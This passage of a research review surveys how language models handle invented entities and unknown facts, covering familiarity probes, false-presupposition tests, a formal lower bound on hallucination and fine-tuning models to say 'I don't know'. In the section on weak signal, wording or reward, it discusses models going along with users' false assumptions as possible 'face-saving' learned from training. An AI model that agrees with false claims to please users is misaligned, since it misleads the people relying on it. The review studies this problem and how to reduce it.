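The test used 50 real entities, 49 famous fictional ones such as Narnia, and 47 made-up ones, including Orrenhaus Labs and the Treaty of Vellmoor. On a sample of 40 from each group, Qwen3-14B gave real entities an average score of 91% and made-up ones 6%. Llama 3.3 70B gave them 92% and 21%. Both models scored famous fictional entities below 10%.

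Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reused the test in November on Qwen3-8B. Real entities scored 94 points higher on average than invented ones such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". So even fairly small recent models can usually tell names like these from famous real ones. Both studies used the test to check whether training on invented documents erodes the gap in scores.

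However, these results make the models look somewhat better at telling real entities from unreal ones than they are. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen wordings and kept the seven that separated the two by more than 50 points in these same two models. The sentence "In truth, X is", completed with "real" or "not real", did not separate them at all. The researchers also dropped five entities that Llama scored on the wrong side of 50%, four of which were made up. The remaining made-up names are mostly coined words that look odd, unlike the "Dock Hill miners' strike" or the Rural Ladder Safety Act. The real entities, such as Mount Everest and penicillin, are very well known.

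A more technical problem is that the two continuations together typically had less than 5% of the total probability for four of the seven wordings in Qwen3-14B and five in Llama. To check for this, Nutter and colleagues let the models write replies and had another model classify them. Across three rounds, Qwen3-14B asserted that made-up entities were real in 1% to 4% of the classified replies, and Llama did so in 6% to 11%. Free replies therefore separated real from made-up entities even better than the probabilities did.

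That check left out replies that called the name neither real nor fictional. The judge's instructions list "not a widely recognized entity" as an example of a reply to mark as unknown, and the main results discard such replies, though this is arguably the best reply to an invented name. A low score on the test means that a model leans towards "fictional" when the only choices are real and fictional. Calling a name fictional is a stronger claim than "I have not heard of it", and the model may have no better grounds for making it.

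### Recognition that does not reach the answer

Some models have different internal activations for real and invented names, yet never refuse to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked twelve chat models about 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, before the answer began, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell real names from invented ones. The probe succeeded in all four families of models, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, ever refused to answer. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers to questions about obscure entities.

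A probe can pick up clues that the model doesn't use, such as slight oddities in the invented names. Brzezinka reduced this risk by matching invented and real names by token count. Steering gives better evidence that the model uses a familiarity signal, at least for Gemma-4-12B. Shifting its activations towards unfamiliarity at a single layer raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%. Shifting them the other way lowered refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero.

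Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, found a similar gap in models' replies. They had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families invent concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and write multiple-choice questions about them. Each model had to treat its concept as real and mark one of four choices as correct. Other models then answered the questions without knowing where they came from.

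When Zhou and colleagues added a fifth choice, "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist", models seldom picked it for questions based on a longer invented description. Yet when shown the description and asked whether it described a real concept, the models answered "no" much more often. The researchers conclude that models can often identify fiction but fail to use this ability when answering questions.

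Their comparison is less controlled than it sounds. The models judged a whole paragraph about the concept in one case and in the other a single question, which offers fewer signs of invention. All of the paragraphs were also invented, so a model that always said "no" would have got a perfect score. The gap is probably real, since the same thing happens often elsewhere, but this experiment doesn't measure its size.

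Its stranger result is that the models agreed with one another. They matched the marked answer on 54% of the questions written from scratch and 86% of those based on an invented description, compared with 25% for guessing. Checking a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar concept with a second chatbot could therefore easily give false reassurance.

The answers to some of the questions can be guessed from the wording. One question is which factor, according to the "theory of Narrative Resonance", does not help a story affect its readers. The choices are universal human experiences, archetypal themes, symbolic motifs and adherence to literary conventions. Someone who has never heard of the theory could guess that literary conventions are the odd one out, just as survey respondents guessed what the Monetary Control Act did.

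Clues like this can't explain all of the agreement. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. For most of the models that wrote questions from a description, the marked answer was the longest choice more than half the time, but always picking the longest would not have produced 86%. Picking the choice whose wording a model gave the highest probability would not have either, since that choice matched the marked answer for about a third of the questions written from scratch and roughly half of the others.

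The models seem to converge as they write. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models found the later ones easier to answer, and they also found longer questions easier. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX 20B did little or no better than chance, while the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their chat versions. This rules out chat training as the cause, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models learned similar associations from similar pretraining text. They couldn't check because most developers had not released that text.

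### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, compared direct questions about whether a political party held a position with loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the truth. They took the positions of four German parties on policies such as abolishing the euro from an official voting guide. In one loaded question, they asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party actually supports. Llama 3 8B answered that there were signs that many voters had been angry about this.

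| Model | Direct questions: right when the answer was "yes" | Direct questions: right when the answer was "no" | Loaded questions: accepted the falsehood | Loaded questions: unclear | Loaded questions: rejected the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 64% | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 50% | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 43% | 64% | 26% | 10% |

Lack of knowledge explains some of these failures. Llama was close to guessing on the direct questions, so it had little basis for objecting to the loaded ones. But models also failed when they had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly. In these cases, GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in all three replies only 53% of the time, and Mistral's most common result was to accept it in all three.

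The parties are real, and only the claims about them are false. A question about an invented law is about something that doesn't exist, like the philosophers' example "How old is the king of France?" The difference may matter because a model can have learned a specific fact that contradicts a claim about the AfD, but it is unlikely to have learned one that contradicts the existence of the Rural Ladder Safety Act. If models fail to challenge false claims when they have learned the relevant fact, they will probably do no better when they have only a signal that a name is unfamiliar.

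Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected replies to loaded questions with true assumptions but did not analyse them, so the study does not show whether models object only to false assumptions. Some of the rejections could come from a general readiness to object.

### Weak signal, wording or reward

One explanation for the gap is that the signal of unfamiliarity is too weak to rely on. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which covers several ways of making models reject false presuppositions. Each improvement made the models worse at questions whose presuppositions were true, mainly because the fact-checking step often rejected claims just because it couldn't verify them. With a strong signal, models could reject more false claims without rejecting so many true ones.

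Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found that unfamiliar names also make models' answers about real things less stable. They asked models whether a true statement was correct after showing them 100 other statements. Some sets described well-known fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and others described invented places such as "Norminsk". Across 21 models, the invented names generally disrupted answers more, and models often stopped accepting over half of the true statements they had previously accepted. This suggests that models have no settled way to classify names they haven't seen before. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model that has just read 100 lines of nonsense might reasonably be less likely to accept the next line.

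Weakness can't be the whole explanation. Brzezinka's probe separated real from invented names in models that never refused, and GPT-4o accepted some false claims even though it had answered correctly six times out of six when asked about them directly.

There is good evidence that a question's wording affects how accurately a model answers. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims, using questions with five levels of presupposition, from none to a strong presupposition that the claim is true. With reasoning off, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 73% at the lowest level to 16% at the highest. Reasoning helped but did not remove the effect. With reasoning set to medium, the same model's accuracy still fell from 79% to 30%, and Qwen 3 8B with reasoning on fell from 80% to 55%. Since a model's stored knowledge doesn't change from one question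 to the next, the wording must affect how much of that knowledge the model uses in its answer.

In the Batkin circuit, the word "sport" pushed the model towards naming a sport while other features pushed towards an apology, and the reply depended on which push was stronger. This suggests that a question that asks for a definition, or offers four choices labelled A to D, may push harder towards an answer than the unfamiliar name pushes against it. Nobody has yet checked this by tracing the circuit under different wordings of the same question.

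Asking a model directly doesn't always reveal what it has registered. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it knew nothing about. Adding the "known" direction pushed it only slightly further towards "yes".

The remaining explanation is that training rewards models for going along with the user. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to face-saving, the human habit of avoiding open contradiction to spare the other person embarrassment. They point out that GPT-4o and Mistral were much more accurate when the right answer was "yes". This is consistent with face-saving, but a simple bias towards the word "yes" would also explain it. The experiment varied neither the training nor the social stakes, so it doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

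The agreement of base models in *Shared Imagination* does not count against this explanation, even though those models had received no training to please anyone. Zhou and colleagues read only the models' probabilities for the letters A to D, so the models had no way to refuse. The result therefore bears on why models choose the same answer, but not on why they answer at all.

Brzezinka's results suggest a simpler version of the training explanation. All four model families registered which names were real, yet eleven of the twelve models never refused. Their developers may never have trained them to use that information to decide when to refuse. This would be a different problem from a reward for agreeing and would need a different remedy.

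The explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the failures. The effect of wording has the best support, because researchers have changed the wording while keeping the claims and the model the same. Training may well be why wording has so much effect, but none of these studies compares a model before and after the relevant stage.

The experiment on invented and obscure laws proposed earlier could separate these explanations if it measured recognition as well as replies. Researchers would ask about each law in several ways, from "Does the Rural Ladder Safety Act exist?" to "How should a farm prepare for its inspection under the Rural Ladder Safety Act?" To compare laws, they could use pairs of questions that differ only in the name, like those of Itai and colleagues. A probe would record the familiarity signal at the end of each question, just before the reply. It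 has to be there because a model processes text from left to right, so the words after a name can't change the activations at the name.

If the signal is weak, the probe should give invented laws and obscure real ones overlapping scores, and most fabrications should be about laws in that overlap. If wording overrides the signal, a model should fabricate even about laws that the probe clearly marks as unfamiliar, and do so more often when the question presupposes more. To test whether reward is the cause, researchers would compare the checkpoints from before and after preference training. If the signal stayed the same but refusals fell, that would suggest the training was responsible.

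In Brzezinka, the familiarity score barely predicted which unknown athletes Gemma-4-12B would refuse to discuss (about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), although activations in later layers predicted refusals well. This suggests that whether the model refuses depends on something computed after the familiarity signal. The result comes from a single model and 42 names in each group.

Sutradhar and Roger used a method that could help show whether a model registers a problem while it describes an invented law. The method translates activations in the model's middle layers into words and counts how often "false", "wrong" and similar words come up. These words came up far more often when the prompt for the unmodified Qwen3-8B contained a false statement than when it contained no statement. However, the unmodified model was processing text that a retrained version had written, so the method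 has yet to be tried on a model's own fabrications.

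## What pretraining teaches about unknown names

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still describe the thing it supposedly refers to. Part of the reason is pretraining, which comes before any attempt to make the model helpful or agreeable.

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. To keep the average penalty low, the model has to match how often each continuation occurs in the text, so "I have not heard of this law" is a good prediction only where writers tend to say that.

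People seldom write that they don't know what a law does. Those who have never heard of the law don't write about it, and those who mention it usually go on to say what it does. Suppose 1,000 documents name a safety Act and continue with "requires", and two of them then break off to admit ignorance. A model that predicts these documents as well as possible gives the admission a probability of 0.2% and spreads the other 99.8% over things that safety Acts require. A new name such as the Rural Ladder Safety Act changes this only if admissions of ignorance follow unfamiliar names more often than familiar ones.

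The admissions that do appear also reflect gaps in the writer's knowledge rather than gaps in the training text. Someone who writes "never heard of it" on a forum may be talking about a law covered in hundreds of pages elsewhere in that text. Obscure laws probably attract more such comments than famous ones, but the comments are a poor guide to what the model's training has missed.

### From judging statements to generating them

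Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model that fits its training text well will make errors even if the text contains none. They use the model to classify statements as valid or invalid, and show that its rate of classification errors sets a lower bound on the rate of errors in the text it generates.

Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. "I don't know" counts as valid. The argument without prompts then runs as follows:

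1. Build a test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are false statements picked at random, so each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test.
2. Use the model as the judge. It marks a statement valid if it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/E, and false otherwise.
3. Look at the false statements it marks valid. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates each with a probability above 1/E. They therefore add at least twice as much to the model's errors in writing as to its errors in judging.
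4. Look at the valid statements it marks false. If they make up a share *b* of the training text, they make up *b*/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives low-rated statements about the same total probability as the text does, so about *b* of its output is low-rated too. Valid statements can fill at most V/E of that output, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.
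5. Add the two kinds of mistake together:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here δ (delta) is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to high-rated statements and their share of the text.

The same formula works for answers to a question, such as the birthday of someone the model has never read about. Leaving out leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it marks everything false. It gets the false half of the test right and the valid half wrong, so its error rate in judging is 50%. The formula then gives a floor of 100% − 2/364, or 99.5%, for its error rate in answering. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

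Pretraining should keep δ small. If a model gave its high-rated statements too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce its training loss, and training tends to find such easy adjustments. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, and even a model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it.

The floor on errors does not apply to every program. A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only reproduced its training documents, but both would be very bad at predicting new text.

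### Facts that appear once

A model can't infer someone's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it can learn the date only if it appears in the training data. To estimate how many such facts are missing from that data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The more species a birdwatcher has seen only once, the more species probably remain unseen. If 20 of the 100 birds in the log belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

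If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A base model will get nearly all of those birthdays wrong, so its overall error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

The guaranteed errors in the proof come from people the model has never seen, and would occur even if it remembered every fact it had seen, however rarely. The birthdays seen once only help to estimate how common such people are.

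The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%. If *s* is the share of once-seen facts, N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term makes the lower bound on the error rate weak for small collections. With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is only about 8% for a million birthday statements and about 18% for 100 million. It can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is close to *s*.

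The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
- Each question has one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of the options and has no connection with the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- For each question, the text contains some fixed share of "I don't know" replies, which may be zero.
- Users ask each question as often as it occurs in the training text.

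Real text contains mistakes, which should raise the error rate. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that users' questions match the training text, and they expect more errors when the questions differ from it. The assumption that answers are unrelated suits dates much better than meanings, since the name "Monetary Control Act" gives some clue to the act's subject.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contains an earlier version of the proof, without questions or "I don't know" replies. In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of once-seen facts, starting from about zero. When they made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the rate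 fell by half in some cases. This fits the theory, in which a model can go below the floor only by giving up calibration.

### Names that appear zero times

No amount of further training text would describe the Rural Ladder Safety Act, because the law is invented, whereas more text from the same source might well mention a real person's birthday that the model hasn't seen. The lower bound applies to the average error rate over questions, weighted by how often they occur in the training text. Questions about invented laws have zero weight, so a model could fabricate an answer to all of them, or to none, without violating the bound.

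The argument applies to invented names only to the extent that the model can't tell them from real names it hasn't seen, and so has to treat them alike. If writers who bring up a person's birthday give the date 95% of the time and otherwise say they don't know it, a model that matches their text will also give 95% of invented people a birthday. Jung and Gonen found that models tend to treat rare concepts much like invented ones, which suggests that models often can't tell invented names from unfamiliar real ones.

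The minimum error rate is lower when the question is whether something exists. With two possible answers and no option to abstain, the factor of two disappears, and the minimum is the lowest error rate that a judge built from such a model could reach. Models that separate real names from invented ones well could therefore answer "Does it exist?" with few errors, as some do.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of tens of thousands of made-up people. Each person had a unique name and six facts, including a birthdate, a university and an employer. The researchers then checked the models' predictions for 16,000 people left out of the training.

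At first, the models learned only how common each university or employer was, and applied those odds to everyone. This is the best anyone could do for an unknown person. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, their predictions for unseen people got worse, because they became confident in particular wrong answers. This confidence didn't seem to come from training on a fixed set of people, since gradually adding new people made little difference.

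An even spread of guesses would also be wrong nearly every time for something like a date, but it would be easier to recognise as guessing. The models' predictions were still less confident for unseen people than for people in the training biographies. But the training text gave the models no wording for this unfamiliarity, because every biography stated all six facts.

### From repetition to fabrication

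Bigger and better-trained models can be worse in one respect. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) took 100 real questions with lists for answers and replaced their subjects with plausible names, after checking that the names referred to nobody. One prompt was "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura:", followed by a "1." for the model to continue from.

These prompts were given to Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same text in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Models with fewer than a billion parameters fabricated about 15% of their answers, while the larger ones fabricated over 30%. Repetition fell as fabrication rose, and no model abstained.

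Ivgi and colleagues counted a false title as fabricated the first time it appeared and as repeated after that, so a model that wrote the same false title 25 times would score one fabrication and 24 repetitions. Scoring fewer fabrications therefore didn't make the small models more honest. The larger models produced more distinct false titles because they were better at predicting what a list of manga looks like, and such lists contain different titles. It is also unsurprising that the models didn't abstain, since a document that begins as a list of manga almost never continues with an admission of ignorance.

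The evidence on longer training and instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) comes from questions about real subjects, such as the colours in the Olympic rings. The researchers again asked for 25 items, far more than exist. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself after reading 2 to 4 billion tokens. With more training, it gave more correct answers and more false ones. Instruction-tuned models generally repeated less and fabricated more than their base versions. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version gave fewer answers of every kind because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

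The same order appeared within single replies. When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight real ones, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then repeated the last four until it reached 25. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition but increased fabrication.

Asking for 25 items encourages padding, but even without a number in the prompt, the larger Pythia models averaged 6.2 false items per list, compared with 2.9 for the smaller ones. Ivgi and colleagues also showed base models three short lists that ended when the facts ran out. Pythia and OLMo hardly changed, but Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often moved on to another topic instead of padding the list. This suggests that some base models can stop in time if the preceding text makes stopping a likely continuation. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly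 all of them fabricate more.

### What base models can tell about their own knowledge

Base models hold information about whether they are likely to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options and when asked whether a proposed answer was true or false.

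Calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and showing the model as many as 20 example questions didn't help. This part of the study is the closest to a question about an invented law, where every substantive option is wrong.

The models were less reliable at judging their own answers. Without examples, they tended to rate these answers as about 50% likely to be true. With 20 examples, their estimates became reasonably calibrated, and the answers the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

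Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model scored a question it could answer above one it couldn't 86% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A model trained only on trivia did so 93% of the time on arithmetic, but 69% on writing Python code and 61% on guessing the last word of a passage. Its scores were also poorly calibrated outside trivia.

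A high score might only mean that the question is easy for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one model answered correctly. Each model's scores averaged 46% to 48% on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the other got right. So the scores reflect some self-knowledge, but they probably depend more on how difficult the question is in general.

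Later results are mixed. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while Ivgi and colleagues cite work in which some popular open models were not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes an example of a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but answered that it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another, the model answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer to the "do you know" version. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such conflicts are.

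### Calibrated without ever saying "I don't know"

A model can be perfectly calibrated over answers and still answer every question about a birthday with a date. If it knows nothing about a person, it can give each date a probability of 1/365, and each date will be right about one time in 365. The probabilities reflect this uncertainty, but the model picks one continuation for its reply, so the user sees a single date and can't tell that the others were equally likely.

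"I don't know" is one possible continuation, so calibration applies to it too. A model that matches the text will never produce it if writers never use it, and will produce it about 1% of the time if writers use it in 1% of the places where a birthday could appear, however little information the model has about the person.

Repeating a question can reveal that a model's guesses are spread over several answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. This check is less reliable if models become confident in one wrong answer, as the small models did with unseen people.

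The minimum error rate applies only to models that stay calibrated to their pretraining text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. Later training can also make "I don't know" much more common than it is in the pretraining text. The title of their 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggests they think the usual tests discourage this.

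## How supervised fine-tuning changes the willingness to abstain

Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage at which developers can show a model when to write "I don't know", but it can also teach the model to answer whether or not it learned the relevant fact in pretraining. Suppose a training example pairs a question about who founded a small company with a reply that names the founder. If the model learned the name in pretraining, it only has to learn to give it. Otherwise, it can reduce its training loss either by memorising this one fact or by learning to answer questions about obscure companies with plausible names. If the target reply were "I don't know", training would push the model towards declining such questions.

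### Default replies to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was by having the base model answer it twelve times and counting the wrong answers. One copy was trained to give the right answer to every question. Another was trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions and to answer the rest. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but for randomly chosen questions.

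As the test questions became less familiar, the copy trained only on right answers made more mistakes, while the copy trained to decline unfamiliar questions declined more often. The copy trained to decline random questions declined about equally often however familiar the question was. So models became selective when the "I don't know" examples were on questions they couldn't answer, not simply because they had seen enough of those examples.

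Kang and colleagues attribute this to a default reply, or "blind guess", that a model learns during fine-tuning to give when it can't answer a question. They tested the idea by fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters, but the right answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities then moved towards an even split between B and C.

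If this account is right, a model asked about an invented law will imitate the answers it was trained on for questions that were unfamiliar to it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used only questions about real subjects.

### Learning new facts and losing old ones

The best-known experiment in this area, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning new facts damages a model's use of old ones, a slightly different question from whether it abstains. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) took questions generated from Wikidata and had PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, answer each one 170 times under varied prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

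The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new test questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the set is unknown, the formula gives about 41% after the model has learned only the known half, and about 36% after it has learned everything. The worst damage came from training only on unknown facts until the model had learned them all. It then got 56% of the best-known facts right, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

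Accuracy also fell on question types absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, a conjecture they credit to John Schulman and others.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) explain the damage differently in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which lost about 15 percentage points on facts it had known. They reasoned that if the model were learning to answer whether or not it knew the answer, learning any unknown fact should do the same harm. To test this, they taught it which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

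Fine-tuning on a million new facts about the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names came closer to real cities in the model's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which a new fact disturbs old facts about similar names.

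This is good evidence about forgetting but little evidence about abstention, because the model had known the answer to every question that measured the damage, so declining was never the right reply. A model could learn a million coded places, keep all of its old facts and still learn the habit of assigning a country to any place name. The result makes forgetting weaker evidence for that habit, but it doesn't affect the experiment by Kang and colleagues.

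Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of old knowledge to about 2 points by penalising the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier version. Training only the attention layers worked about as well, although the model then learned almost none of the new facts. Both methods protect old knowledge, but neither gives the model examples of declining to answer.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an effect that could matter more for invented names. They taught a model facts about made-up people through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about people. When every fine-tuning example of one type of fact, such as university major, was about someone new to the model, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it had already read about. The drop was smaller when the training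 set also included known facts of the same type.

The fine-tuned model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored the attention and recovered much of the lost accuracy. Models seem to detect unfamiliar entities from their names, so a model that gives names less weight may also become worse at detecting invented ones. Dang and colleagues did not test this, because they measured only accuracy on facts the model had learned.

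### Building examples of "I don't know"

Developers have to find out what a model knows before they can train it to say "I don't know" to the right questions. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. Each target reply then gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaced the answer.

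One answer per question is a noisy test, so other researchers sample several. The table below illustrates this with ten samples. Four of the questions come from Gekhman and colleagues' data, but the sampled answers are hypothetical.

| Question | Correct answer | Ten sampled answers | Share correct | Entropy | Target if the model must get half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes ×10 | 100% | 0 | Ernest Holmes |
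| Who wrote *Wolf Hall*? | Hilary Mantel | Hilary Mantel ×8, Philippa Gregory ×2 | 80% | 0.50 | Hilary Mantel |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Punta Gorda ×4, Belmopan ×6 | 40% | 0.67 | I don't know |
| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Journalist ×1, film director ×3, actor ×3, musician ×3 | 10% | 1.31 | I don't know |
| Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana ×10 | 0% | 0 | I don't know |

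With only one sample, the *Wolf Hall* question would have a 20% chance of counting as unknown, and the Toledo District question a 40% chance of counting as known.

The entropy column measures how much the samples disagree. It is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of samples that give each answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by entropy, marking the half with the highest entropy as "unsure", which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This method fails on the Benedict question because the model says Louisiana every time. The question therefore counts as certain, and the target becomes "Hubbard County" followed by "I am sure", which would train the model to state confidently a fact it hasn't learned.

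*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3 family, describes a procedure for finding questions that the model answers incorrectly instead of declining. Llama 3 is given a passage from the pretraining text, writes a factual question about it, and answers the question several times. The model then checks each answer against the passage and rates how informative it is. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training target. The informativeness rating excludes questions that the model already declines.

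This procedure draws its questions from documents about mostly real things, so it would rarely if ever produce a question about an invented law. The model has to generalize from facts it failed to retain to things that never existed. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated very few dates, which could be partly due to this training, but the larger Llama 3 70B fabricated them much more often.

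Zhang and colleagues tested that extension more directly, with questions about made-up concepts. The table gives the share that each model refused:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 7% | 1% | 96% |
| LLaMA 7B | 2% | 21% | 99% |
| LLaMA 13B | 5% | 2% | 98% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which every target is the correct answer, made two of the three models abstain less often and the third more often. Each model changed in the same direction on two other sets of unanswerable questions. So training on answers alone doesn't always reduce abstention, at least in models that seldom abstained before training.

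The "unsure" examples had a large effect in all three models. But the test included no matching real concepts, so the high abstention rates could partly reflect general caution.

Zhang and colleagues measured selectivity on ordinary questions using average precision, a score that is high when the answers a model is most confident about are mostly right. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, R-Tuning changed this score by less than 4 points in either direction for the two smaller models, but raised it by 10 to 17 points on three of four tests for the 13B model. The smaller models may therefore have learned mainly to express doubt more often, while the largest also got better at doubting its wrong answers.

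Gekhman and colleagues measured what such training costs. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered everything and got 43.0% right. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

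| Training targets for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones, a trade most users would probably accept. The replacement also prevented most of the damage from longer training. Accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, and the share it answered fell only slightly, to 55.6%.

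### Refusals that spread to known facts

Other experiments have found a larger loss of correct answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that fine-tuning on labels based only on correctness reduced the share of correct answers by more than a third on two datasets. The share fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

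One of the two reasons they give is that questions which look alike to the model can get opposite labels. A model might learn to decline the question about Toledo District but answer one about a neighboring district. If it can't tell the two apart well, it will sometimes decline both.

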